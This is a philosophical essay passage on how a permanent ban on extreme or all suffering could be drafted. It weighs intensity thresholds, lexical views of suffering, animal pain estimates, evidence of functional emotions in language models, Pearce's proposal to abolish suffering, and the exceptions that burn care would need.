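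The after-effects of torture depend on more than the intensity of the suffering. In the 2007 study, survivors who had felt less in control during their torture were more likely to have PTSD. Their overall distress during torture did not predict PTSD to a statistically significant degree once the analysis accounted for their sense of control, although it did predict depression. The activists had often prepared themselves for torture, which may have protected them afterwards without making the electric shocks hurt much less.

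The study is less informative about whether physical torture does more lasting damage. PTSD affected 45 percent of the people who had suffered no physical torture and 60 percent of those who had suffered physical torture beyond beating. The difference was not statistically significant, but the first group contained only 20 people. The estimate is compatible with no effect and also with a doubling of the odds of PTSD at each step up in severity.

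Lasting harm is therefore useful evidence that something terrible happened, but its absence proves very little, especially in digital minds. An owner could torture a digital mind and then restore a copy saved beforehand, which would have no after-effects because it would not remember the torture.

### How long the agony must last

Welfare Footprint records intensity separately from duration, so even one second of scalding can count as excruciating. If a ban exists because of how agony feels, there is no obvious reason to exempt short agonies. A ban on intended suffering could include them with little difficulty, since people rarely have a good reason to deliberately cause even a second of agony. Including them would be harder if the ban also covered foreseen suffering, because setting a dislocated joint can cause a moment of terrible pain.

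A minimum duration would avoid some of these cases, but it would need to account for how duration affects suffering. Vinding points out that a pain of constant intensity may be bearable at first and unbearable later. Gómez-Emilsson noticed a mild version of this with an injured joint. He rated the pain at 2 out of 10 for most of the day, but began to call it a 3 as it wore him down. A ban based only on peak intensity could miss suffering of this kind, including much of what makes isolation and sleep deprivation so bad.

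It is safer for a ban to set a threshold of intensity first and treat duration as evidence that a victim has reached it. Combining intensity and duration in one total would require a rate for converting between levels of pain, and Welfare Footprint says that no scientific evidence establishes one. In its example, one bird spends 1,000 hours in Hurtful pain and another spends 5 hours in Disabling pain. The two have suffered equally only if Disabling pain is 200 times as bad, and the project leaves that judgment to its readers.

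### Animals

Animals can't rate their pain, so researchers must infer it. Welfare Footprint considers brain and hormone changes, the effect of painkillers, what animals choose when they have options, and how much an injury disrupts normal activity. For each stage of an injury, it then estimates the probability of each of the four pain levels. "Likely", for example, means 60 to 89 percent. Researchers can challenge and revise these estimates, but nobody can yet check them directly against what the animal feels.

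Prey animals tend to hide signs of pain, because a visible injury attracts predators. Welfare Footprint therefore warns against confusing visible pain behavior with the degree to which pain disrupts an animal's life. It holds that animals cannot conceal pain at the highest level, but the signs of such pain must vary with the body, since a fish, for example, cannot scream.

Tomasik's consent test is also difficult to apply to animals. A hen can't agree to bear pain now for a reward next month, because nobody can explain the offer to her. Researchers can find out what she would give up for relief, such as food or safety, and use that as a substitute for consent, provided they allow for what the species can understand. An animal that can't connect a lever with relief won't press it, however much pain the animal is in.

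### Digital minds

A digital mind may show none of the human signs of agony. It may have no muscles to tense and no voice, and its owner could disconnect whatever outputs it has. Duration is also harder to measure, because a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain could experience almost seventeen minutes in one second. A ban would have to count time as the mind experiences it, and it isn't clear how to do that when the owner can pause the mind, slow it down or run it in separate steps.

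Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can describe agony fluently, but they learned to do so from human writing. Researchers have therefore begun to look inside the models. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies of functional emotions, wellbeing or welfare. These terms refer to internal states that affect behavior somewhat as feelings do, whether or not the model feels anything.

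In one of these studies, researchers at Anthropic told the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a user had taken some Tylenol for back pain, and varied the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's internal activity shifted along a direction that broadly separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. This is evidence that something in the model varies by degree. But the user was the one in danger, and the researchers found that the model uses the same representations for its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. An inspector who treated a strong reading as a sign of the model's own agony might therefore raise a false alarm when the model was reading a war novel.

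*AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) found that models try to end bad experiences. Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier and used the answers to score each conversation. Models given a button that ended the conversation, similar to Tomasik's "Stop" button, tended to use it more when the score was low, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams cautions that the models may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate. Pressing the button also had no stated downside, so it doesn't distinguish mild dislike from something unbearable.

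Other experiments do involve a trade-off. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a model chooses a number from 1 to 3 and earns that many points, but choosing 3 brings "a momentary feeling of pain". The prompt describes the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", or gives it a number up to 10. A model that gave up points only for the worst descriptions would show that it ranks the words as people do. But because the experimenters chose the stated intensity, the result couldn't show how intense anything was for the model.

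*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports finding no earlier study that separated a model's representation of pain from its representation of negative experience in general. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) propose three tests of whether a model has a welfare-like state, though a mild state could pass all three. Different measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behavior outside the setting that produced it. A model whose training has shifted its welfare should also still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

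The criteria for excruciating pain suggest that a more relevant question is whether a state takes over the system's processing. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the states Anthropic found do not. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, whereas a language model performs the same fixed sequence of computations whatever it represents. This argument may rule out too much, because a fixed sequence of computations can still give some information far more weight than the rest. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a model's "attention" narrows.

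The third study in Williams's review is slight evidence that processing can break down. Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with rewards and penalties, and identified the internal activity that went with failure. When they amplified this activity during mathematics problems, the model kept doubting itself and interrupting sound reasoning to start again. That looks a little like pain disrupting thought, but low confidence would explain it equally well. According to Williams, none of the three studies tested whether these states bias attention or memory, or whether a model would act to change its own state, as a person does by taking a painkiller.

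Such tests could strengthen the case that one state is worse than another for the same model. Comparing a model's state with human agony is much harder. Ren and colleagues estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences, but the units of their scale come from each model's own pattern of choices, so two models with the same negative score may not be in equally bad states. Nor is there a known way to compare a score with the pain of a burn or a cluster headache. At present, nobody has good reason to trust any numerical threshold for agony in digital minds that a permanent ban might set.

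## Whether extreme suffering differs in kind from milder suffering

A ban limited to extreme suffering treats it differently from all milder pain. Some philosophers think the two differ in kind, so that no number of headaches is as bad as torture and no amount of joy makes up for it. If they are right, drafters have a principled reason to ban extreme suffering absolutely and leave milder pain to ordinary law; otherwise, the limited ban needs some other justification.

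### Two lexical claims

One bad is lexically worse than another if some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second. The term comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Knutsson distinguishes two claims of this kind. The first compares bads with each other and holds, for example, that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The second compares bads with goods and holds that no amount of good can counterbalance some forms of torture.

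One claim is that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of milder suffering. Another is that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Neither claim implies the other. Someone who thinks that happiness never makes up for pain, but that all pains add up, accepts the second claim and rejects the first, because on that view enough pinpricks are worse than a century of torture. Someone else might think that torture is worse than any number of headaches but that a sufficiently wonderful life could make up for it. The first claim would help to justify limiting the ban to suffering above some threshold of severity, and the second would help to justify refusing exceptions for the sake of some benefit.

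The definition also leaves open how much torture is needed to be worse than any amount of discomfort. Two years might be enough even if one second is not. A ban that covers very brief agonies would need the stronger version, on which any amount of torture is enough.

Many people find the second claim plausible. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* cites an informal survey in which roughly 45 percent of 99 people said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering, however many extra happy years they got in return. Because opinion is so divided, it can't settle the question.

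### The sequence argument

The usual argument against the first claim uses a series of cases that runs from agony to discomfort. In a version that Vinding adapts from Tomasik, the first case is a person burning at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. In each later case, the temperature is 10 degrees lower than in the one before and the burning lasts ten times as long.

| Step | Temperature | Duration |
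|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 °C | 1 day |
| 1 | 490 °C | 10 days |
| 2 | 480 °C | 100 days |
| 3 | 470 °C | 1,000 days, or almost three years |
| 10 | 400 °C | 10 billion days, or about 27 million years |
| 45 | 50 °C | 10⁴⁵ days |

Each step seems worse than the one before, because lasting ten times as long seems to matter more than being ten degrees cooler. If so, the last step, which is only uncomfortable heat, must be worse than the first.

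Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out the premises of a similar argument about pain intensity.

- **Finite Spectrum:** A finite series of intensities leads from torture down to the pain of a hangnail, and neighboring intensities differ by a barely perceptible amount.
- **Tradeoffs:** For any period of pain, some much longer period of slightly milder pain is worse.
- **Transitivity:** If one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

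Together these premises entail that enough years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

The argument also threatens the second lexical claim. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes three beliefs that can't all be true: happiness can outweigh small pains, no pain is infinitely worse than any other, and no amount of happiness could outweigh a day in hell. If a day in hell is only finitely many times as bad as mild nausea, and enough happiness outweighs the nausea, then enough happiness also outweighs the day in hell. Tomasik doesn't know which to give up.

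### Replies to the sequence argument

Vinding first replies that the chain wrongly equates heat with suffering. A person who stayed at 50 degrees for long enough would eventually feel far worse than uncomfortable, so the last step might be worse than a day of agony. This is a good objection to the table, but not to Pummer's version, which describes intensities of pain rather than temperatures.

Vinding's test of unbearability sets the threshold at the point where the sufferer can no longer consent. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, since losing the ability to consent is an important change. But it doesn't explain why a pain just past that point should be worse than any amount of pain just short of it.

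Tomasik imagines giving his "Stop" button to a simulated person who is offered a large reward for enduring a minute in hot water. If the simulation were repeated at every temperature from 40 to 150 degrees, she might press the button at 55, 57 and 58 degrees and at every temperature above 60. A bigger reward or a better mood would change the results. Even if she can bear 56 degrees but not 57, the two pains may feel almost the same.

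Another reply is to deny Tradeoffs, by holding that at some point in the chain the next, slightly milder experience is not worse than the one before, however long it lasts. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem puts such a break between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, defends the idea by noting that most theories already accept one break of this kind. They hold that a slightly unpleasant experience is worse than any number of neutral ones, even though the step between them is tiny. Perhaps the step into agony likewise adds a new dimension of badness. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because neutral experiences contain nothing bad to add up, whereas pains just short of agony contain a great deal.

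One could also deny Tradeoffs by supposing that extra duration matters less and less, so that the total badness of a mild pain never passes some limit. Pummer responds by imagining a coin toss in which you die at once if it lands heads, and endure some pain for a very long time and then die if it lands tails. You are offered a candy bar before you die on heads, but in return the pain on tails would last many times longer. If the badness of the pain had almost reached its limit, the extra pain would add almost no badness, so you should accept, however many times longer it would last. Pummer finds that very implausible.

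A third approach accepts that the line is vague. In Vinding's toy model, the claim that one state is lexically worse than another can be partly true. Suppose it is true to degree 0.01 that each state in a series is lexically worse than the next. If the degrees add up, then after 100 steps it is completely true that the first state is lexically worse than the last, although there is no sharp break anywhere. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson 2021) uses this kind of logic to answer sequence arguments.

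The lexical view is more credible as a theory if the boundary of extreme suffering is vague, since "bald" and "tall" are also vague and still mark real differences. But a vague boundary is less help to someone who has to act. An agent choosing between the first state and each of the others in turn would have to switch its choice somewhere, and degrees of truth wouldn't determine where. Tomasik adds that if unbearability comes in degrees, a speck of dust in the eye might be unbearable to a tiny degree, and enough specks could then outweigh torture.

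Rejecting the lexical view doesn't remove every difficulty of this sort. Lexical views about good lives must either rank some life above any number of slightly worse ones or leave a great many populations unranked. *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* concludes that *Archimedean* views, which hold that enough of a lesser good can always outweigh a greater one, face a similar dilemma.

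The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used sequences like these to challenge transitivity. Pummer shows that giving it up doesn't help much. He compares every pain in the series with two years of torture. A much longer period of torture is plainly worse than that. If extra duration can make up for slightly lower intensity, a long enough period of slightly milder pain should also be worse than the two years. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a long enough period of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture, without using transitivity.

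Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, raises a further problem for denying that "better than" is transitive. He adds three years of ecstasy to each stage of a similar series and assumes that this exactly balances a year of agony, making the first stage neutral. A few stages later, the pain lasts much longer and the stage as a whole is bad. If each stage is worse than the one before, and anything worse than something bad is also bad, then the last stage is bad too. But opponents of transitivity judge the first stage worse than the last, so they must say that something neutral is worse than something bad, which is harder to believe than either lexical claim.

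### Compensation that grows without limit

In 2025 a defender of the second lexical claim proposed making the threshold less abrupt by having the happiness needed to compensate for suffering grow without limit as the suffering approaches it. At the threshold, no finite amount is enough. Compensating for some suffering below the threshold would already take more happy lives than the universe could hold. On this view, the final step to "no amount" is small compared with the increases before it.

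The case for the proposal starts with a perfectly rational and informed person who cares only about her own pleasure and pain, and who will live through everyone's life in turn. The proposal's author thinks she would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture, no matter how much happiness she was offered afterwards in return. Someone who thinks she would accept has little reason to adopt the proposal.

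The view conflicts with continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), a number can represent the value of each outcome and the agent will prefer the gamble with the highest average value. Suppose that a wonderful world is better than a mediocre one, which is better than a world containing agony. Continuity requires some gamble between the wonderful world and the agony to be exactly as good as the mediocre world. On this view no such gamble exists, because any chance of agony, however small, makes the gamble worse than the mediocre world. An agent can reject continuity and keep the other three axioms, so the view is at least consistent.

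The argument for a threshold is incomplete, because the happiness needed to compensate for a pain could grow without limit as the pain got worse and still be finite for every pain. This would be true if, for example, the happiness needed were the square of the pain's intensity. Defenders of a threshold therefore need a separate reason to think that compensation becomes impossible at some particular intensity.

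The proposal's author had intended to insist that agony of any duration counts, but he is no longer confident about microseconds, because a nanosecond of touching a hot pan may not feel like a nanosecond from the middle of an hour of touching it. After reading objections, he also accepted that his claim more or less fails if small physical changes near the threshold make only small differences to how the suffering feels. A comment below *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* suggests instead that suffering just below the threshold feels extremely different from suffering above it. Nobody yet has a scale of suffering good enough to test this prediction about experience.

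### Mogensen's argument about whole populations

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a version of the second claim from principles that many people accept, though he doesn't endorse the result. The conclusion is that some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one such life makes the world worse, however many good lives are added with it.

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
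- For any group of good lives, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the whole addition bad, even if those lives are only just not worth living.

He also assumes that any two populations can be ranked (completeness), that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the ranking doesn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect (separability).

The first stage of the proof shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives, then a single tortured life is too. Suppose a single tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad ones. By separability and transitivity, ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand.

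The second stage combines any number of good lives with enough barely bad lives that adding them all would be bad. Replacing all the barely bad lives with one tortured life makes things worse still, so adding the good lives and the one tortured life is worse than adding nobody.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject at least one of the principles, and each rejection has a cost.

| Principle rejected | Cost |
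|---|---|
| Transitivity | Better-than comparisons can go round in a circle |
| Separability | Whether to have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived |
| Completeness | Some populations have no ranking, and a large enough number of tortured lives still outweighs any number of good ones |
| The premise about tortured lives | Enough barely bad lives could be worse than ten billion lives of agony |
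| The premise about good lives | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones |

Giving up completeness helps less than it seems to. It might then take ten billion tortured lives to outweigh all the good ones, but Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, and ten billion is one in a billion billion of that number.

Mogensen thinks the worst consequence of accepting the conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since some future life will almost certainly be bad enough. *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that killing and frustrated preferences might be comparably bad, and that humanity might reduce suffering elsewhere. These points could block the inference that extinction is desirable, but they don't change how good lives rank against tortured ones.

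The premise about good lives may be the easiest to give up. Mogensen describes a theory that rejects it. The theory gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial goods and bads. The second score matters only when populations tie on the first. An excellent life then outweighs any number of barely bad ones, so the proof fails. Some values are still lexically superior to others under this theory, but enough deep good can outweigh a tortured life.

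Even if Mogensen's argument succeeds, it applies to whole lives. In the settlement described earlier, a million people each endure an hour of unbearable pain, but their lives are good overall. None of them has a tortured life in his sense, so his conclusion gives no reason to forbid the settlement.

### The critics' case

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone enjoys a century of bliss, after which one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain just short of severe. A lexical view with a sharp threshold favors the second outcome, however many people it contains.

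The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that if the line falls between discomfort and genuine pain, the second outcome is only a century of mild discomfort. Defenders of a ban on torture-level suffering can't give that reply, because suffering just below their line is nearly torture. They would do better to say that the line is vague, as the Center also suggests, and accept that the lexical view then gives no clear answer near it.

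*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes a blackmailer who threatens to put one person through extreme suffering unless you inflict almost-extreme suffering on a million others. If the lexical view requires you to agree, it also requires you to agree each time the blackmailer adds ten more victims. The essay considers letting lesser sufferings add up to cross the threshold together, but then, near the threshold, avoiding one more trivial pain would matter more than any amount of joy.

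These cases count heavily against a lexical view with a sharp threshold, but the blackmail doesn't work against every ban. An agent under a constraint against causing extreme suffering can refuse, because the blackmailer would be the one causing it. The blackmail does work if the agent's goal is to minimize extreme suffering, or if the ban also covers failing to prevent it.

### A firm rule without a difference in kind

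The law can draw a line where there is no difference in kind. A speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour can be sensible even though driving at 101 is hardly more dangerous. Similarly, someone can want an absolute rule against torture even if they think that enough headaches are worse than torture and that enough happiness could outweigh both.

One reason is that torture is certain to cause agony, but an interrogator who believes it will save lives may have the wrong prisoner or get a false confession. Suppose that officials allowed to torture in emergencies would do so a hundred times and be right once. A ban is better unless the one justified case does more good than the other ninety-nine do harm.

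Another reason to allow no exceptions is that rulers could abuse them. A ruler who wants to hurt his enemies can describe almost any situation as an emergency. This matters more if he controls the police, the courts and the evidence, as someone who had locked in a political system might.

People can also support the same ban while disagreeing about whether suffering has a lexical threshold. Tomasik notes that someone who required more than a million times as much happiness to outweigh suffering would reach roughly the same practical conclusions as someone who thought no amount was enough.

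A moral constraint against using people can also support the ban. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, rather than because no amount of happiness could outweigh her misery. His reaction changes if the child lives in a distant country, the city doesn't depend on her suffering, and rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the child's misery is far from the worst possible, so the story is a poor test of the lexical view. The story still shows that someone can condemn deliberate cruelty without holding that view.

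These reasons support a weaker conclusion than the lexical view would. They show that nobody should have permission to decide when torture is justified, but leave open whether it ever could be. If later judges, human or artificial, could reliably identify the rare cases where it is, the argument from error would weaken, and a permanent ban would still forbid torture in those cases. The danger of abuse is a reason to accept that loss, because anyone who wanted an exception would claim to be a reliable judge.

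The arguments from error and abuse also apply mainly to deliberate cruelty. Surgeons and road builders sometimes foresee that their work will lead to agony, but the benefits of that work are often easier to check, and they have less motive to invent them. These arguments also don't show that a future containing some agony is worse than an empty one, or that preventing a tiny chance of agony should take priority over everything else. Someone who accepts only these arguments could support an absolute ban on the interrogator's torture and still want to weigh the settlement's million hours of pain against its billion good lives.

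## Banning all suffering

A ban on all suffering would cover everything from agony to boredom and stubbed toes, so it would not need a threshold for torture-level suffering. Its main difficulty is that ordinary life constantly causes suffering, often as part of things people value.

### Why a narrow ban may not be enough

Most suffering may be too mild for a ban on extreme suffering to cover. Torture is rare, whereas illness, loneliness and chronic pain are part of most long lives. If suffering adds up, the total amount of milder suffering could be greater than that of all agony. Someone who thinks torture is worse than any amount of milder suffering will reject that comparison, but can still think people shouldn't cause the milder kind.

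A narrow ban might also make everything below its threshold look acceptable. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), on animals used in research, calls for a ban on procedures that cause severe pain that is likely to last and can't be relieved. Below that limit, evaluators weigh the likely harm to the animals against the project's expected benefits. This doesn't prove that the limit made milder pain acceptable, since people experimented on animals long before it existed, and the preamble also sets the goal of eventually replacing live animals. The danger would be greater with a permanent ban, because later legislatures could repeal their laws on milder suffering while the ban on torture stayed in force, and people might conclude that only torture had ever mattered.

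Technology might also let us avoid suffering that now seems necessary. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, considered labor pains desirable and healthy, and that some people in 1847 still believed pain was vital to surgery. If lawmakers then had permanently banned suffering but exempted surgical pain, the ban might still allow surgeons to operate without anesthetic. Today's drafters could make a similar mistake by exempting depression or grief.

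### Two ways to stun a chicken

Chicken slaughter shows how much a narrow ban can leave out. Many slaughterhouses stun chickens in an electrified water bath before killing them. Some electrical settings damage the carcass less but are worse at making the birds unconscious. Welfare Footprint, which divides pain into four levels, estimates how many seconds an average bird spends at each of the three most severe.

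| | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating | Total | Excruciating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective stunning** | 62 | 70 | 1 | 133 | 0.8% |
| **Stunning set for low carcass damage** | 68 | 156 | 70 | 294 | 23.8% |

A ban on Excruciating pain alone would cover less than 1 percent of the time in pain under effective stunning and about 24 percent under the weaker setting. Extending the ban to Disabling pain would raise these shares to 53 and 77 percent.

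The narrow ban would also prevent some pain below its threshold. A slaughterhouse that switched to effective stunning because of the ban would spare the average bird 69 seconds of Excruciating pain and another 92 seconds of milder pain. But the ban would do nothing about lameness, which causes an average fast-growing chicken about eleven and a half days of Hurtful and Disabling pain and no Excruciating pain. Only about one second in 14,000 of the combined pain from lameness and slaughter under the weaker setting is Excruciating.

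These shares count a second of Hurtful pain the same as a second of being scalded alive, and hardly anyone believes the two are equally bad. Weighting the seconds by severity would be better, but nobody knows the right weights, and the result depends heavily on them. With illustrative weights of 1 for Hurtful, 10 for Disabling and 1,000 for Excruciating pain, Excruciating pain accounts for 57 percent of the badness of slaughter under effective stunning and 98 percent under the weaker setting. Including lameness lowers its share under the weaker setting to about 2.5 percent. The 70 seconds of Excruciating pain would be as bad as the Disabling pain of lameness alone only if Excruciating pain were, second for second, about 2,800 times as bad as Disabling pain.

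A total also doesn't show how pain is distributed among birds. A few birds in agony and many birds in milder pain can produce the same figure. The average of 70 seconds includes some birds that stay conscious until they are scalded and endure an estimated 116 seconds of Excruciating pain. The figures for lameness leave out its further effects, such as infection and lost sleep. Welfare Footprint's estimates support the claim that most of a chicken's time in pain falls below the top category, but they can't show that pain below that category accounts for most of the badness.

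### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce thinks technology could make all suffering unnecessary. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposes replacing pain and malaise with "a motivational system based on heritable gradients of bliss". People would still feel better at some times than others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. A drop in pleasure, rather than pain, would make someone pull their hand back from a fire.

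Pearce considers three methods of ending suffering in HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers would produce uniform bliss, but people would stop responding to their surroundings. Drugs might work better, though everyone would need them for life. He puts most hope in genetic engineering. Twin studies suggest that each person's mood fluctuates around a partly heritable set-point, and a few people are nearly always very happy while remaining energetic and productive. Parents who could choose their children's genes might gradually raise the set-point for everyone.

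The proposal assumes that differences in feeling guide behavior whatever the absolute level, so a drop from bliss to contentment would work as well as a drop from contentment to pain. That is plausible for everyday choices, and Pearce notes that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference while enjoying both far more. It is less clear for emergencies. Severe pain works partly by taking up all of a person's attention, and someone who still felt good while burning might not hurry to escape.

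Pearce's other option is to leave detecting harm to machines or prostheses that feel nothing. He doubts that conventional digital computers will ever be conscious in any interesting way. If he is wrong, the machines might suffer instead, and a ban that protected digital minds would forbid his solution.

In HedWeb's *High-Tech Jainism* (2014), Pearce describes phasing out experience below "hedonic zero", which assumes a natural boundary between good and bad feeling. Even if this succeeded, whether people still suffered would depend on the definition of suffering. A slightly less blissful moment doesn't feel bad, so it isn't suffering on the felt-quality account. But if it makes the person feel an urgent need for change, it involves craving, which is suffering under tranquilism. Pearce's proposal therefore suits a ban on bad feeling much better than a ban on craving.

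One patient offers some evidence about whether such a life is possible. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman in Scotland who, at 66, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after hand surgery that is normally painful. She later scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and reported never panicking, even in a recent road accident. She was married, had two children and was fit and active. However, she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh, and arthritis had badly damaged her hip without causing her pain. She also had long-standing memory lapses. Her case supports Pearce's view that contentment doesn't have to make people passive, but no gentler feeling had replaced pain in warning her of injury.

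On HedWeb, Pearce rejects "coercive happiness" and describes lasting well-being as an option for anyone who wants it. A permanent ban on all suffering would go further than this voluntary approach. If it took effect before the technology to prevent suffering existed, it would forbid much of ordinary life. Drafters could delay the ban until the technology was ready, but it would protect nobody in the meantime.

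### The pinprick argument

The pinprick argument is an objection to negative utilitarianism, which in its strict form holds that only reducing suffering matters. In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, Pearce supposes that life's only unpleasant experience was a single pinprick, and asks whether it would be better if life had never arisen. A strict negative utilitarian has to say yes, however much joy life contained.

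The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses another version, from Gustafsson. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss and then a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If pinpricks add up and there are enough people, the strict view implies that the outcome with torture is better. The Center replies that this doesn't follow if torture is worse than any number of pinpricks.

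Supporters of a wide ban don't have to be negative utilitarians, and they can value joy highly. But their ban has a smaller problem of the same kind, because it would forbid vaccinations. They could reply that a pinprick isn't real suffering, since it involves no emotional distress. Pearce thinks this reply looks ad hoc when negative utilitarians give it, because somebody must decide where real suffering begins. He also points out that classical utilitarians have a pinprick problem. If the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one more pinprick would seem to justify destroying it. That may help negative utilitarians against their rivals, but it doesn't make a ban on vaccinations more sensible.

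Setting a minimum level of suffering would solve the problem. Under the European Union directive, the use of an animal counts as a regulated procedure only if it may cause harm at least equal to "the introduction of a needle" by a competent vet. Any such level is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it slightly too high would exempt only trivial pains, whereas the same mistake with a torture threshold could permit something terrible. The ban would no longer cover all suffering, but it would still cover almost everything its supporters care about, provided that it counted many pinpricks to the same victim together.

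### Pain as a warning

People born unable to feel pain show how useful pain is. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with one form of the condition. All five had lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor injuries became infected. Three had lost the tip of their tongue in childhood, three had broken limbs, and one had needed an amputation below the knee.

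Some of this damage may have other causes. The same mutation seems to make infections more likely for reasons nobody understands, and four of the five patients came from one family. But injuries are also common in other forms of the condition. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man whose painless fractures and repeated small injuries left him with swollen, unstable and deformed joints in his thirties.

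Pain has partial substitutes. Zhang and colleagues recommend daily checks of the feet, hands and joints, and Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, note that careful medical attention can lengthen patients' lives. But a daily check may not find a burn until hours after it happened. Removing physical pain also would not end suffering, because the five adults still felt painful emotions.

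This objection doesn't affect a ban that covers only the suffering people inflict on each other, since nobody inflicts the pain someone feels after accidentally touching a hot stove. It matters if the ban also requires people to prevent suffering, or forbids them to create beings that can feel pain. Such a ban would need an exception for pain that warns of injury until a good substitute existed. If the exception then expired, the ban could eventually cover all suffering. A permanent exception would let people preserve pain that no longer protected anyone.

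### Grief, effort and remorse

Some apparent counterexamples disappear if suffering means feeling bad overall. Vinding (2020) uses the word this way in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, so an experience can contain pain or bittersweet sorrow without being suffering. A runner who is enjoying her run isn't suffering, even if her legs ache. Many pinpricks don't count as suffering under this definition either, but the last miles of a marathon, fresh grief, and remorse that keeps someone awake at night still do.

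An exception for suffering that people accept for themselves would allow running a marathon. *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian* (Contestabile, 2016) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's example of a hungry person who stays to the end of a film because her enjoyment outweighs her hunger. Making her leave would be worse for her and no better for anyone else. The law would need to stop makers from exploiting the exception by designing minds to accept misery. The exception also wouldn't cover ending a relationship with someone who wants it to continue, which often causes great distress. Few people would want a permanent law that made them stay, so a ban that covered foreseen suffering would need a further exception for such choices.

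Pearce answers that guilt, anxiety and discontent could keep their functions without feeling bad. This might work for remorse if its purpose is to make wrongdoers apologize and change their behavior. Grief is harder to replace. The bereaved mother discussed earlier, who doesn't want her grief to stop, would probably not accept a slight dip in her bliss as a substitute. If the pain itself is part of what she values, only an exception will satisfy her. A ban with exceptions for suffering that people want to keep is a ban on unwanted suffering, though that may be what most of its supporters have in mind.

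### The burn ward

Limiting the ban to suffering above a minimum level wouldn't exempt burn care. *The Role of Ketamine as a Component of Multimodal Analgesia in Burns* describes changing dressings and removing dead tissue as "excruciatingly painful", and according to *The Role of Dexmedetomidine in Burn Care*, standard pain relief may not be enough. Even a ban limited to extreme suffering would apply to these procedures if it covered foreseen side effects.

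Better care could reduce the problem. In the ketamine study of 165 patients, those who received the drug needed on average half as much of the opioid fentanyl during the procedure. They were also older, and the study was observational, so the drug may not explain the whole difference. *Dressing-Change Frequency in Acute Hand Burns* suggests that dressings designed to stay on for several days may reduce pain because staff change them less often. *Ultrasound-Guided Axillary Brachial Plexus Block for the Management of Graft Site Pain* suggests that staff may under-treat the pain of dressing changes because they expect patients to tolerate it for a short time. Recruitment for that trial took longer than planned because burns specialists had already begun booking nerve blocks for their patients.

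Until burn care is painless, a wide ban will need an exception for it, and the wording of that exception could determine how much suffering the ban prevents. German law forbids causing an animal "pain, suffering or harm without good reason" (Aiwanger's translation in *Animal Protection Act (Germany)*). Without the last three words, this would be about as wide as a ban can be. But World Animal Protection points out that the law doesn't define a reasonable reason, so much depends on who interprets it. With an exception like this, a permanent ban would only require people to justify the suffering they caused, and later rulers could accept worse and worse justifications.

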